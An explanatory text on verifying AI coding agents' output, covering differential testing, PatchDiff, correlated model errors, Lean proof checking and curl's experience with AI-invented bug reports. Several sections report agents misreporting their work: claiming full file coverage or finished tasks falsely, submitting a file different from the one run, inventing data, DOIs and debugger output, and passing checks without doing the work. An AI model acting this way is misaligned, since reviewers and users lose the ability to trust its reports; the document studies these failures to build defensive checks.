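Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, measured the processor time and memory needed to run the tests in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of Python problems. Across 194 reference patches, a run took a median of 6 seconds of processor time and an average of 15 seconds, and median peak memory use was 216 MiB. An ordinary laptop can handle this easily. The measurements exclude preparing the environment and cover only the benchmark's tests for each problem. A project's full suite, such as Django's with more than 17,000 tests, can take much longer.

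Mutation testing takes far more processor time because the suite has to run again for every mutant. Leith used 679 mutants per project to compare whole suites. Running a suite 679 times would take 68 minutes of processor time at 6 seconds per run, and almost three hours at 15 seconds.

Google reduces the work of mutation testing by selecting only the most useful mutants, according to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026). Meta runs its system overnight on spare computers, and only for changes it considers high-risk. Most teams can run their ordinary tests on every submission and run mutation testing only when the test suite or the model that writes the tests has changed.

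## Differential testing against another version

Differential testing compares a program's results with those of a second version run on the same inputs. This lets a gate check thousands of inputs without anyone working out the right answers, but the verdict is only as reliable as the second version.

### How the comparison works

Suppose a shop gives customers one loyalty point for every $5 they spend, rounded to the nearest whole point, and an agent has translated the shop's program from Python to TypeScript. A gate can compare the two versions in four steps:

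1. Generate inputs, such as 1,000 random order amounts between $0.01 and $1,000.
2. Run both versions on each amount and save the results.
3. Normalise the results, which means removing differences that don't matter. If each receipt includes the time of printing, for example, the gate deletes that line from both.
4. Report the remaining differences, with the inputs that caused them.

Here the versions give different results for an order of $12.50, which is worth exactly 2.5 points. Python's `round` rounds an exact half to the nearest even number and gives 2 points, while `Math.round` in TypeScript rounds it up to 3. The translation looks right line by line, so a reviewer could easily miss the difference.

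Normalising takes the most judgement, because a gate has to ignore differences in timestamps, random IDs and list order without also ignoring real faults. If this gate treated results within one point of each other as equal, for instance, it would never report the rounding problem.

The outputs can also match because both programs failed to start and produced nothing. Anthropic (2026), in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*, recommends testing a check before relying on it by confirming that it passes the original program and fails a deliberately broken copy.

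### How many inputs are enough

Let d be the share of possible inputs for which the two versions differ. One random input misses the difference with probability 1 − d, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − d)^n. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is therefore

1 − (1 − d)^n.

In the loyalty program, the versions differ for orders of $2.50, $12.50, $22.50 and so on. That is one amount in every 1,000, so d = 0.001. If the gate tests 1,000 random amounts, it has a 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent, chance of finding the fault.

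| Share of inputs that differ | 200 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |

Extra random inputs help little with the last row, and many branches of real programs are at least that rare. A branch may run only when a file is missing, the account is closed and it is the last day of the month. To reach it, the gate needs directed inputs, which a person or program chooses by looking at the conditions in the code. For the loyalty program, these are amounts worth a whole number of points plus exactly half a point. Half of those amounts expose the fault, so ten picked at random would miss it only about once in 1,000 attempts.

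In larger programs, choosing inputs is sometimes not enough to reach all the code. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at American Express that compares programs in COBOL, an old business language, with their Java translations. The system tried six methods of searching for inputs, and all six stalled at nearly the same point. In a program of 4,114 lines, the search reached 110 of the 142 paragraphs (named blocks of COBOL code). Many of the other 32 ran only after a particular sequence of results from files and databases.

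The system then had an agent make matching changes to both programs, for example by forcing a stand-in for the database to return a chosen value. This let the tests reach 25 more paragraphs, and the finished set covered 91.9 percent of the program's branches. Some of the forced paths may never occur in real use, but a difference between the two programs on one of them is still worth knowing about.

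### Choosing the version to compare with

| Reference | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version of the program | Refactoring, translation and migration | Contains the old bugs |
| Established implementation | Standard file formats and well-known calculations | Rarely exists for a company's own code |
| Human-written fix | Measuring agents on past bugs | Doesn't exist for new work |
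| Second model's answer | New work with no other reference | May contain the same mistake |

The previous version is usually the easiest to get, since the project already has it. How to interpret a difference from it depends on the task. *Refactoring* means reorganising code without changing what it does, so any difference is suspicious and a gate can reasonably block the change. A bug fix, however, is meant to produce at least one difference.

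A fix that causes no difference also deserves attention. *ADAPT* (2026), which describes an agent that writes tests for pull requests, treats a test that passes both before and after the change as uninformative. If even tests aimed at the reported bug give the same results on both versions, the tests may be weak or the fix may have no effect. The results don't show which, so the gate should return "unresolved".

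### Translations and migrations

Translating a program into another language suits this method well, because the new version should do exactly what the old one did. Kling, the founder of the Ladybird web browser project, used two coding agents to translate part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (2026) reports that the work took about two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines. Kling required the two versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output.

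They did so on 65,359 tests, with no regressions. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side, which tested them on real websites. According to Ladybird's February 2026 report, the new version is now the default, and a setting still lets people run and compare both.

Requiring byte-identical output avoids having to decide which differences to ignore, but restricts how the new program can work. Kling had the Rust code copy internal details of the C++ version just so the outputs would match, and expects to simplify the Rust code later.

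The tests for a migration can also miss differences between the old and new versions. Anthropic describes how its employee Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust. The new version had a million lines of code and passed all of Bun's existing tests before Sumner merged it, but nineteen regressions appeared afterwards. The whole migration, including both translation and checking, cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

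Mike Krieger, also at Anthropic, had no such test suite for a Python program that agents translated into 165,000 lines of TypeScript. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the outputs, and agents fixed the new program until the outputs matched in all seven. Claude then designed a larger set of tests and ran it four nights in a row, finding small problems the seven scenarios had missed.

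For each test, the American Express system checks that both programs entered the same paragraphs, made the same requests to files and databases in the same order, and finished with the same values. After the system repaired the differences it found, the Java program matched the 4,114-line original in all 166 tests. Ferenczi and colleagues warn that a translation could still differ in ways the comparison does not check, such as how it rounds decimals during a calculation.

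They also point out that matching the old program means keeping its bugs. If the shop's Python program had always given too few points for a $12.50 order, the TypeScript version would have to do the same to pass the comparison. A migration team often wants this, because other systems may depend on the old behaviour and the team can fix the bugs separately. But a match shows only that the two programs are compatible, not that either is correct.

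### How PatchDiff compares two fixes

PatchDiff compares an agent's patch with the fix that a human developer wrote for the same bug. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, built it to find wrong patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Instead of generating random inputs, it has a language model read both patches and write tests aimed at the difference between them:

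1. PatchDiff skips any patch whose code is identical to the human fix.
2. It runs the project's tests on both patched programs and records which functions call which. From this it selects up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the changed code, preferring those closest to the change.
3. For each function, it gives the model both patches, the relevant code and an example of how an existing test reaches the change. The model writes ten candidate test files, each of which should pass with one patch and fail with the other.
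4. If a file doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail with both, the model gets two chances to repair it.
5. PatchDiff discards tests that don't focus on the selected functions. It runs the rest 20 times with each patch and keeps those that pass every time with one patch and fail at least once with the other.

One of the bugs was in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With a certain setting turned off, creating an ordinary point failed with an error about "imaginary coordinates", although the point had none. The human fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off. The patch passed because ordinary points now worked, but it also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff generated a test that tried to create such a point, which raised an error with the human fix but not with the agent's patch.

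Wang and colleagues studied 877 patches, written by three tools from 2024 and 2025, that had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8 percent of the patches failed. A gate can catch these failures by running the full suite.

PatchDiff found that 29.6 percent of the patches behaved differently from the human fix, and the full suite would have caught fewer than a fifth of these. Two conventional test generators found no differences in a subset of 133 patches, partly because they often failed to produce any tests for these projects. PatchDiff found 56 in the same subset.

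The researchers then examined 77 of the divergent patches by hand.

| Judgement | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Certainly correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to decide | 51 | 66.2% |

From this they estimate that about 11 percent of passing patches were wrong. The true figure could be higher, since some of the undecided patches may be wrong and PatchDiff can't find every difference. PatchDiff used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably find more differences. But current agents may write fewer wrong patches, so these percentages are a poor guide to today's rates.

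The undecided cases came from bug reports that left out details. In one, a user asked for a fix to an error when saving figures from the plotting library Matplotlib. A reloaded figure lost its link to the drawing surface with the agent's patch but kept it with the human fix. The user hadn't specified which behavior they wanted.

This makes automatic rejection hard to justify. If a gate had rejected all 77 patches, between 4 and 55 of those rejections would have been mistakes. It is better to ask the reviewer about a difference and attach the input and both results.

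Behaviour that nobody asked the agent to change is a good place for reviewers to start. In 27.3 percent of the sample, the agent's patch changed some behaviour that the human fix did not change, whereas only 5.2 percent differed because the agent had left something out. Eight of the 22 wrong patches were wrong because of such extra changes.

### Asking whether a change was intended

PatchDiff can't work as a gate in its original form because no human-written fix exists when an agent submits new work. The gate has to compare the new code with the previous version instead. *DiffTestGen* (2026) describes a tool that does this for pull requests. A language model uses the changed code, the documentation and a map of which functions call which to write tests that behave differently before and after the change. The tool reruns every test on both versions and ignores differences caused by flaky tests.

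When the old version is the reference, differential testing flags intended changes as well as mistakes. Meta's system for catching bugs in proposed changes has the same problem, and engineers confirmed 8 of the 41 possible bugs it reported. Only 231 of the 22,126 tests in that study passed on the old version and failed on the new one, so even candidate bugs were uncommon.

Meta also tried a simpler method that treated each change as a bug and did not tell the model what the change was for. This produced a candidate for 4.0 percent of changes, about half the rate of the method that first worked out the change's purpose and risks. Knowing the purpose also helps to judge a difference in behaviour. Becker and colleagues give more weight to a difference if the engineer meant only to reorganise the code, remove unused parts or add something new, because none of these should alter existing behaviour.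 A value that becomes empty is also suspicious if nobody edited the line that sets it.

The wording of the question affects how many false alarms a team can tolerate. Instead of showing engineers the test, Meta sends them a short message describing what changed, for example that an expression used to be true and is now false. A question about the order of items in a large data structure takes far longer to answer, so the system prioritizes differences that are easy to judge.

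For the loyalty program, the message could read: "An order of $12.50 used to earn 2 points and now earns 3. Is this intended?" The shop's owner can answer that without reading any code and might well prefer the new result.

### Why two models can make the same mistake

When there is no earlier version, a team can have a second model write the same program, then compare the two programs' results. This works only if the models make different mistakes, because the gate can't detect a mistake that gives the same result in both programs.

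In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the idea of running several independently written programs and trusting the majority. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests.

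Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, we would expect about 126 such inputs, given the programs' individual failure rates.

The students had made some of the same mistakes without talking to one another. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student remembered only one of those cases. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but gives different answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, not the instructions.

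Some supporters of majority voting criticised the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents forty years after the original. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

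The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Most of the faulty ones calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain the points if they are nearly in a line. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

In each language, at least two programs failed together on 419 of the million inputs. By the formula above, 200 random tests have only about an 8 percent chance of exposing a fault that rare. Comparing two of these programs would often have missed it too, because in 121 of the 210 possible pairs where both programs had some fault, the two failed on exactly the same inputs.

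Ordinary programming problems show a similar pattern. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 contest problems in five languages. Among programs that passed basic tests, 65.9 percent of pairs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than chance would predict. For edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 71.8 percent. This makes differential testing less effective, because directed inputs usually target edge cases. Changing the model reduced the overlap more than changing the language did, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

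Models also share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. Several models can similarly invent the same package name.

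It is less clear whether better models will make this problem worse. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to agree on a wrong answer, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones. Both may be right, because the first study compared wrong answers and the second compared which tests a program failed.

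Combining models can still help. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed on their own, so a vote could not improve on them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

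However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so in most cases where the majority was wrong, some model disagreed with it. A vote discards that disagreement, but a gate can send any disagreement to a reviewer. But a single weak model can raise a false alarm on any question the others got right, so adding models increases both the reviewer's work and the chance of catching a mistake.

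## Checking an agent's account of what it did

Agents usually submit a report with their work, and a reviewer who reads "all tests pass" may not check much else. Suppose an agent has trained a program to sort customer reviews into positive and negative. Its report makes three claims that each need a different check.

| Claim | Check | What the gate needs | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All 42 tests pass" | Run the tests again in a clean copy | The code, the test command and fixed software versions | Seconds to minutes |
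| "I downloaded the 10,000 reviews" | Compare the claim with a log | A record of the agent's actions, kept by the system it runs in | Milliseconds |
| "Accuracy rose to 91%" | Recompute the number | The program's saved answers and the correct ones | Under a second |

### How often completion reports are false

The rates measured in 2026 vary widely, partly because the studies count different things. Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in more than a third of work reports.

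*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models by having them review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and comparing each final report with a log of what the agent had read. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 reviews. They claimed full coverage in 409 of these and didn't mention the gap in another 213, so 55 percent of all the reviews were misleading.

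Agents that wrongly claimed to have done a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the faults the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had looked at every file.

Smyth and colleagues designed these tasks to require thorough reading, because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. False claims seem to be much rarer in smaller jobs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small coding tasks, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished job. In 12 runs, most configurations never claimed to have finished after taking the shortcut, and two did so twice. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) confirmed only 13 exaggerated reports in several hundred steps of coding work.

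The rate of false completion claims also depends on whether it is calculated over all conversations or only the failed ones. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with models from late 2025 and early 2026. In 616 of them, the agent claimed to have completed a task, but the final state of the system showed that it had not. Those 616 were 6.2 percent of all the conversations and 35.6 percent of the failed ones.

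### Running the command again

To check "All 42 tests pass", the gate starts a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. It copies in the code, installs only the packages the agent listed and runs the test command. The claim holds if 42 tests run and none fails. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) defines a project's reproducibility by a similar procedure. The container needs to be fresh because an agent may install a package without listing it, and the tests then pass on the agent's machine but fail elsewhere.

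A re-run often fails for reasons unrelated to whether the agent's claim is true. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for business agents, describes a clean-copy test of its own software. The first package would not install because part of the code's history was missing. Once someone supplied it, all 108 reference runs gave the expected scores, though the tester recorded 11 obstacles. Human work has the same problem. Matter cites one study in which only 25 percent of published files in the statistics language R ran at the first attempt. The gate should therefore return "unresolved" if the set-up fails, and reject the claim only if the command runs and gives a different result.

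Results that depend on chance are harder to reproduce. Training usually begins with random settings and takes the examples in random order, so two runs of the same program might reach 90.6 and 91.3 percent. A *random seed* is a number that fixes these choices, and the agent should save it along with the software versions and the data. Even that may not be enough if the program calls a language model. According to *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026), language models can give different outputs even with settings that should prevent it.

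The gate therefore needs a tolerance. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which had agents re-analyse published studies, allowed the main results to differ by up to 15 percent, although in practice they matched almost exactly. For a reported accuracy of 91 percent, that rule would accept anything above about 77 percent, which is far too lenient. A better tolerance is based on how much the results vary across several training runs with different seeds.

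Many developers of research agents don't publish what others would need for a re-run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examines 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research.

| Released publicly | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 of 24 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 of 24 | 71% |
| Seeds or logs of runs | 9 of 24 | 38% |

One person classified the systems, and the team did not test whether the released code runs. The figures cover only what developers publish, and some of them may save seeds and logs privately. A company that runs its own agents can save both automatically.

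How long a re-run takes depends on the claim. Tests often finish within seconds, but repeating an experiment can take hours or days, according to Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) in *The Last Human-Written Paper*. Their proposed review system saves time by using less data and shorter training. These smaller runs can show whether a new method beats an old one, but they can't confirm the figure of 91 percent. The agent that repeats the experiment never sees the reported numbers, so it can't copy them. If testing a claim would take too many resources, the system marks it "unverified".

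A re-run also repeats any mistake in the code. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an agent that analysed the water balance of large river basins but did not account for how much of each grid cell was land. A re-run would have reproduced its results, which looked plausible and were within a few percent of the correct ones.

### Comparing the report with a log

The gate can't re-run every action. A website may have changed since the agent downloaded data from it, and repeating an email action would send the email again. In these cases, the gate can check a log instead. The model only requests an action, such as a download, and the software around it carries out the action and can record what happened.

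*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that creates a receipt for every such action. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a *hash* of the output, which is a short code that changes if the output changes. The software signs each receipt with a secret key that the model doesn't have. If the agent says it found five emails but the receipt records three, the gate rejects the claim.

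In tests on simulated answers, the system caught 94.2 percent of references to actions that never happened and 87.6 percent of wrong counts. It added less than 15 milliseconds per answer. But Basu created the errors by altering correct answers, for instance by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", and agents' real errors may be less clear-cut.

The log also has to show which version of a file the agent ran. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program for repairing code and reported that the final version had worked on both development examples. The submitted file differed from every version the agent had run. A gate can catch this by comparing the submitted file's hash with the hashes in the log.

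Matching a written report to a log is the hardest part to automate. Smyth and colleagues could use fixed rules to determine which files an agent had read, but they used a language model to decide what the report claimed. A team can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring agents to submit each claim as a record with separate fields for the command, the result and the supporting log entry.

Language models are bad at judging from the whole log whether an agent succeeded. Advani tested five older models on customer-service conversations, measuring how often each rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. The best model scored 64 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. Scores were apparently low because the models treated confident language as evidence of success.

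A simple classifier based on word patterns scored about 83 percent. When it flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of conversations, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, though half of its flags were wrong. A change in writing style can also mislead it. It is more useful for choosing which reports to check first than for rejecting them.

An agent's report can match the log even when its work is bad. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 cases in which coding agents failed to do what was asked. The agents had run tests in 99.7 percent of these cases, and in 61.3 percent the last test run had passed and the agent claimed success. DeployBench's early stops followed the same pattern.

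### Checking the result of an action

A log of commands doesn't show whether they had the intended effect. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) took 45 sequences of router configuration commands from AI agents and replayed them on a test network. Of these, 32 produced the network the task called for. A check that saw only the commands and their immediate results rejected all 45, including the 32 that succeeded. The researchers' own system, EvidenceNet, queried the routers after the changes and judged all 45 correctly.

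Those queries are useful only if the answers are recent and come from the right router. In a second test, the researchers gave EvidenceNet 27 evidence files in which the answers looked right but were out of date, came from the wrong router or belonged to a different record. A check of the content alone accepted all 27, while EvidenceNet's fixed rules rejected them all. In 18 of the 27, the network was working properly and only the evidence was bad, so it makes sense for a gate to collect the evidence again before rejecting the work.

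### Recomputing reported numbers

If the agent has saved its program's answers, the gate can check a reported accuracy without retraining the program. Suppose the agent saved answers for 1,000 test reviews. The gate compares them with the correct labels and counts 874 matches, so the accuracy is 87.4 percent and the claim of 91 percent is false. To check that accuracy "rose", the gate needs both the old and new programs' answers to the same reviews. It should also confirm that none of those reviews were in the training data, because a program can score well on examples it was trained on.

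*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used recomputation to judge whether agents had reproduced results from machine-learning papers. A language model audited each agent's report, treating it as unverified. It traced every number to the run that had produced it and, where the logs were not enough to check the number, wrote a script to recalculate it from saved files. An agent scored zero if it had copied the number from the paper. The auditor confirmed a successful reproduction in 73 of 400 attempts.

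Human graders mostly agreed with the auditor's verdicts, with an F1 score of 0.82 out of 1. F1 combines the share of the auditor's confirmations that were right with the share of real successes it found. The recalculation is an executable check, but it still relied on the model's judgement about which files and formula to use. A team that always reports the same few measures can write the scripts once and avoid relying on that judgement.

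*When AI Analysts Disagree* applies a stricter rule that every number in a report must come from a script that has passed an audit. An agent that types in a number itself fails the check, even if the number is correct. This might annoy someone who wants a quick summary, but it saves the reviewer from tracing each figure.

Recomputation can still confirm a wrong result if the scoring script contains a mistake. For this reason, *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes rerunning the original scripts from writing new ones independently. In that project, an audit reproduced all the main numbers exactly but found a fault in a program that extracted the data.

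The saved answers may also be fabricated. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) asks the reader to pick the real results from two plausible tables, both of which are invented. It argues that the evidence has to come from a record made while the experiment runs, by a process the author doesn't control.

### Keeping the gate outside the agent's control

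*Building to the Test* (2026) found that an agent may satisfy a check without doing the work. The gate should therefore run where the agent cannot change it, and the agent should not be able to change the log, the tests or the stored correct answers either.

In EvidenceNet, agents plan and propose changes to the network, but separate software carries them out and collects the evidence. The agents can't edit the evidence or the list of requirements, and they can't overrule a failed check. The checks run again just before the system accepts the work, in case something has changed.

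This protects the record only if the software that creates it is trustworthy. A signature shows who issued a record and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether it was true. Zhang and colleagues assume that the routers report their state honestly, and their system can't detect changes made outside it.

A team may have no trustworthy log if the agent runs on another company's service. Basu suggests opening every web page the agent cites and repeating any calculations. This caught 78.4 percent of invented web addresses and added 200 to 500 milliseconds of delay.

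### Rules for known defects

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether language models could catch defects that EvidenceNet's rules did not cover. They took six clean evidence files and made four altered copies of each, one for each type of defect:

- an outdated snapshot of the network
- output from a command that was not on the approved list
- an observation that a later one contradicted
- a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a router

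All 24 altered files had the correct format and passed the existing gate. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, then judged every file three times. Both accepted all 24 altered files and all six clean ones every time. A short rule-based checker, written for these four defects, rejected all 24 altered files and accepted the six clean ones.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the defects and wrote the checker to find them. The checker detects only those four kinds, so a file with a fifth kind of defect would pass. The 24 files also came from only six originals, and larger models might have done better. Still, the experiment is a good argument for writing a rule for a known defect instead of relying on a model to notice it.

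Teams often learn about defects only after something has gone wrong. Kuznetsov and colleagues list 28 incidents from four systems that they built for Earth science. Several of their rules began this way:

| Incident | Rule added afterwards |
|---|---|
| After a failed download, agents filled variables named like climate-model output with random numbers | A check blocks code that does this |
| In one literature review, 7 of the 21 DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) had appeared in none of the agent's search results | Every DOI must match a source the agent retrieved |
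| Agents presented invented climate averages and cited real datasets as the source | A tool that can't reach its data must report a failure |
| An agent retrieved the same temperature data five times and calculated nothing from it | A run with three or more retrievals and no calculated statistics fails |

The random-number rule has since caught more cases. But the list is a collection of examples, and Kuznetsov and colleagues warn against using it to estimate how often such incidents happen. The figure of 7 in 21 comes from a single session.

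Faults in the surrounding software caused some incidents. In one, an update broke the component that searched the scientific literature. The system recorded each crash as an empty search result, so agents told users that no relevant documents existed. The search should have returned "unresolved".

These rules can also reject good work. Many legitimate simulations use random numbers, so a rule that blocked all use of random numbers would be useless. The DOI rule would reject a real paper that the user had supplied, unless the gate counted the user's files as retrieved sources. (The DOI rule does not check whether a real paper supports the statement that cites it.) The rule about retrievals would fail an agent whose only task was to download data.

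## Claims that cannot be executed

A gate can't directly check some claims in an agent's work, such as "this theorem is true" or "attackers could exploit this bug", because there is no log to consult or command to rerun. Such a claim can become checkable if the agent has to supply something runnable with it, such as a formal proof or an input that triggers the bug. For a claim like "this design is better", it is hard to think of anything runnable the agent could supply.

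### Proofs that a program can check

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is a programming language for mathematics. A user writes the statement of a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from definitions, earlier theorems or a few basic assumptions called axioms. Lean rejects the proof if any step fails this check. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the code.

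A file can still look verified when it isn't. For example, an author can write `sorry` in place of a proof, then use the unproved theorem to prove others. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four increasingly strict checks.

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Compile the file | The kernel accepts a proof of the theorem, given everything the file imports |
| List the axioms | Reveals gaps and extra assumptions anywhere in the theorem's dependencies |
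| Run lean4checker | Rechecks the stored proofs, which catches code that adds theorems behind the kernel's back |
| Run comparator | Builds the proof in isolation and compares its theorem with a statement that someone wrote separately |

The manual puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same class as deliberately misleading ones. It considers comparator necessary only when the stakes are high, as in competitions with large prizes, but a gate runs automatically and may as well use the strictest check. (Even comparator has let false theorems through, because of a kernel bug that the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) lists as fixed.)

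No check in the table can show that the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. The post's version uses natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles the statement without an error, but would reject any proof of it.

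The opposite mistake, a statement that covers too little, is more dangerous for a gate. If the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem covered only n = 4, an agent could supply a valid proof, because Fermat proved that case. The proof would pass, and only someone who read the statement would notice that most of the theorem was missing.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

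About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, according to Xena. Formalizing the whole proof would have exposed the error, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean code prevents errors, because all three stem from the same mistake and more than half of the manuscripts had no code.

The presence of Lean code doesn't mean that Lean has checked a paper's main result. Of 290 theorems that came with code, the code for around 38 (13 percent) did not state the main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Still, a gate that checked only whether a paper had Lean code that compiled would have marked that paper as verified.

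Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, also found that many of the written papers differ from their formal versions, sometimes significantly. Someone therefore has to compare the two, which can take a lot of reading. For example, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, the library of definitions that human experts have checked.

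The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. According to the Xena post, nobody its author had met claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

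Compiling a proof can also take more memory than is available. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and one writer who tried to compile it ran out of memory. It compiled on a machine provided by Anthropic with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A team can limit how much people have to read by agreeing on the formal statement before the agent starts. Comparator can then check every attempt against that statement, and nobody has to reread the statement unless it changes.

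Some other results are hard to find but easy to check. Ding and colleagues note that AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, accepts a method only if it is algebraically valid. Likewise, an agent that claims to have disproved a general rule can supply a counterexample to check.

### Bug reports that come with a reproducer

Curl is an open-source program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. For several years, people sent its maintainers security reports that an AI model had made up. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), examines one of them. The supposedly faulty function did not exist, the reported crash did not happen, and the output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, was invented.

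Curl first tried to control who could send reports. According to LWN, Stenberg added a form that required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. In January 2026 curl ended its bug bounty, the programme that paid people for finding vulnerabilities.

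A gate can test the report instead of the reporter by requiring a *reproducer*, an input or short program that triggers the fault. The check has four steps:

1. Build the version of the program that the report names, using the project's own source code.
2. Run the reproducer in an isolated container, with a tool that detects memory errors.
3. Compare the result with the report. If the report describes a crash in a certain function, the program should crash there.
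4. If the report includes a fix, apply it and run the reproducer again. The fault should disappear.

The invented report would have failed this check because its crash never happened. The check needs to use the project's own source code because a reproducer could come with an altered copy of the program, much as agents in Matter's experiment wrote substitutes for missing packages. A real fault may appear only on one type of computer or under certain timing, so "unresolved" is often a better verdict than "fail" when a detailed report doesn't reproduce.

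Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports to curl have practically disappeared since spring 2026. AI-written reports now often include good reproducers, which used to take people a lot of work. It is unclear how much the reproducers contributed to the change, because curl had also stopped paying for reports and the models had improved.

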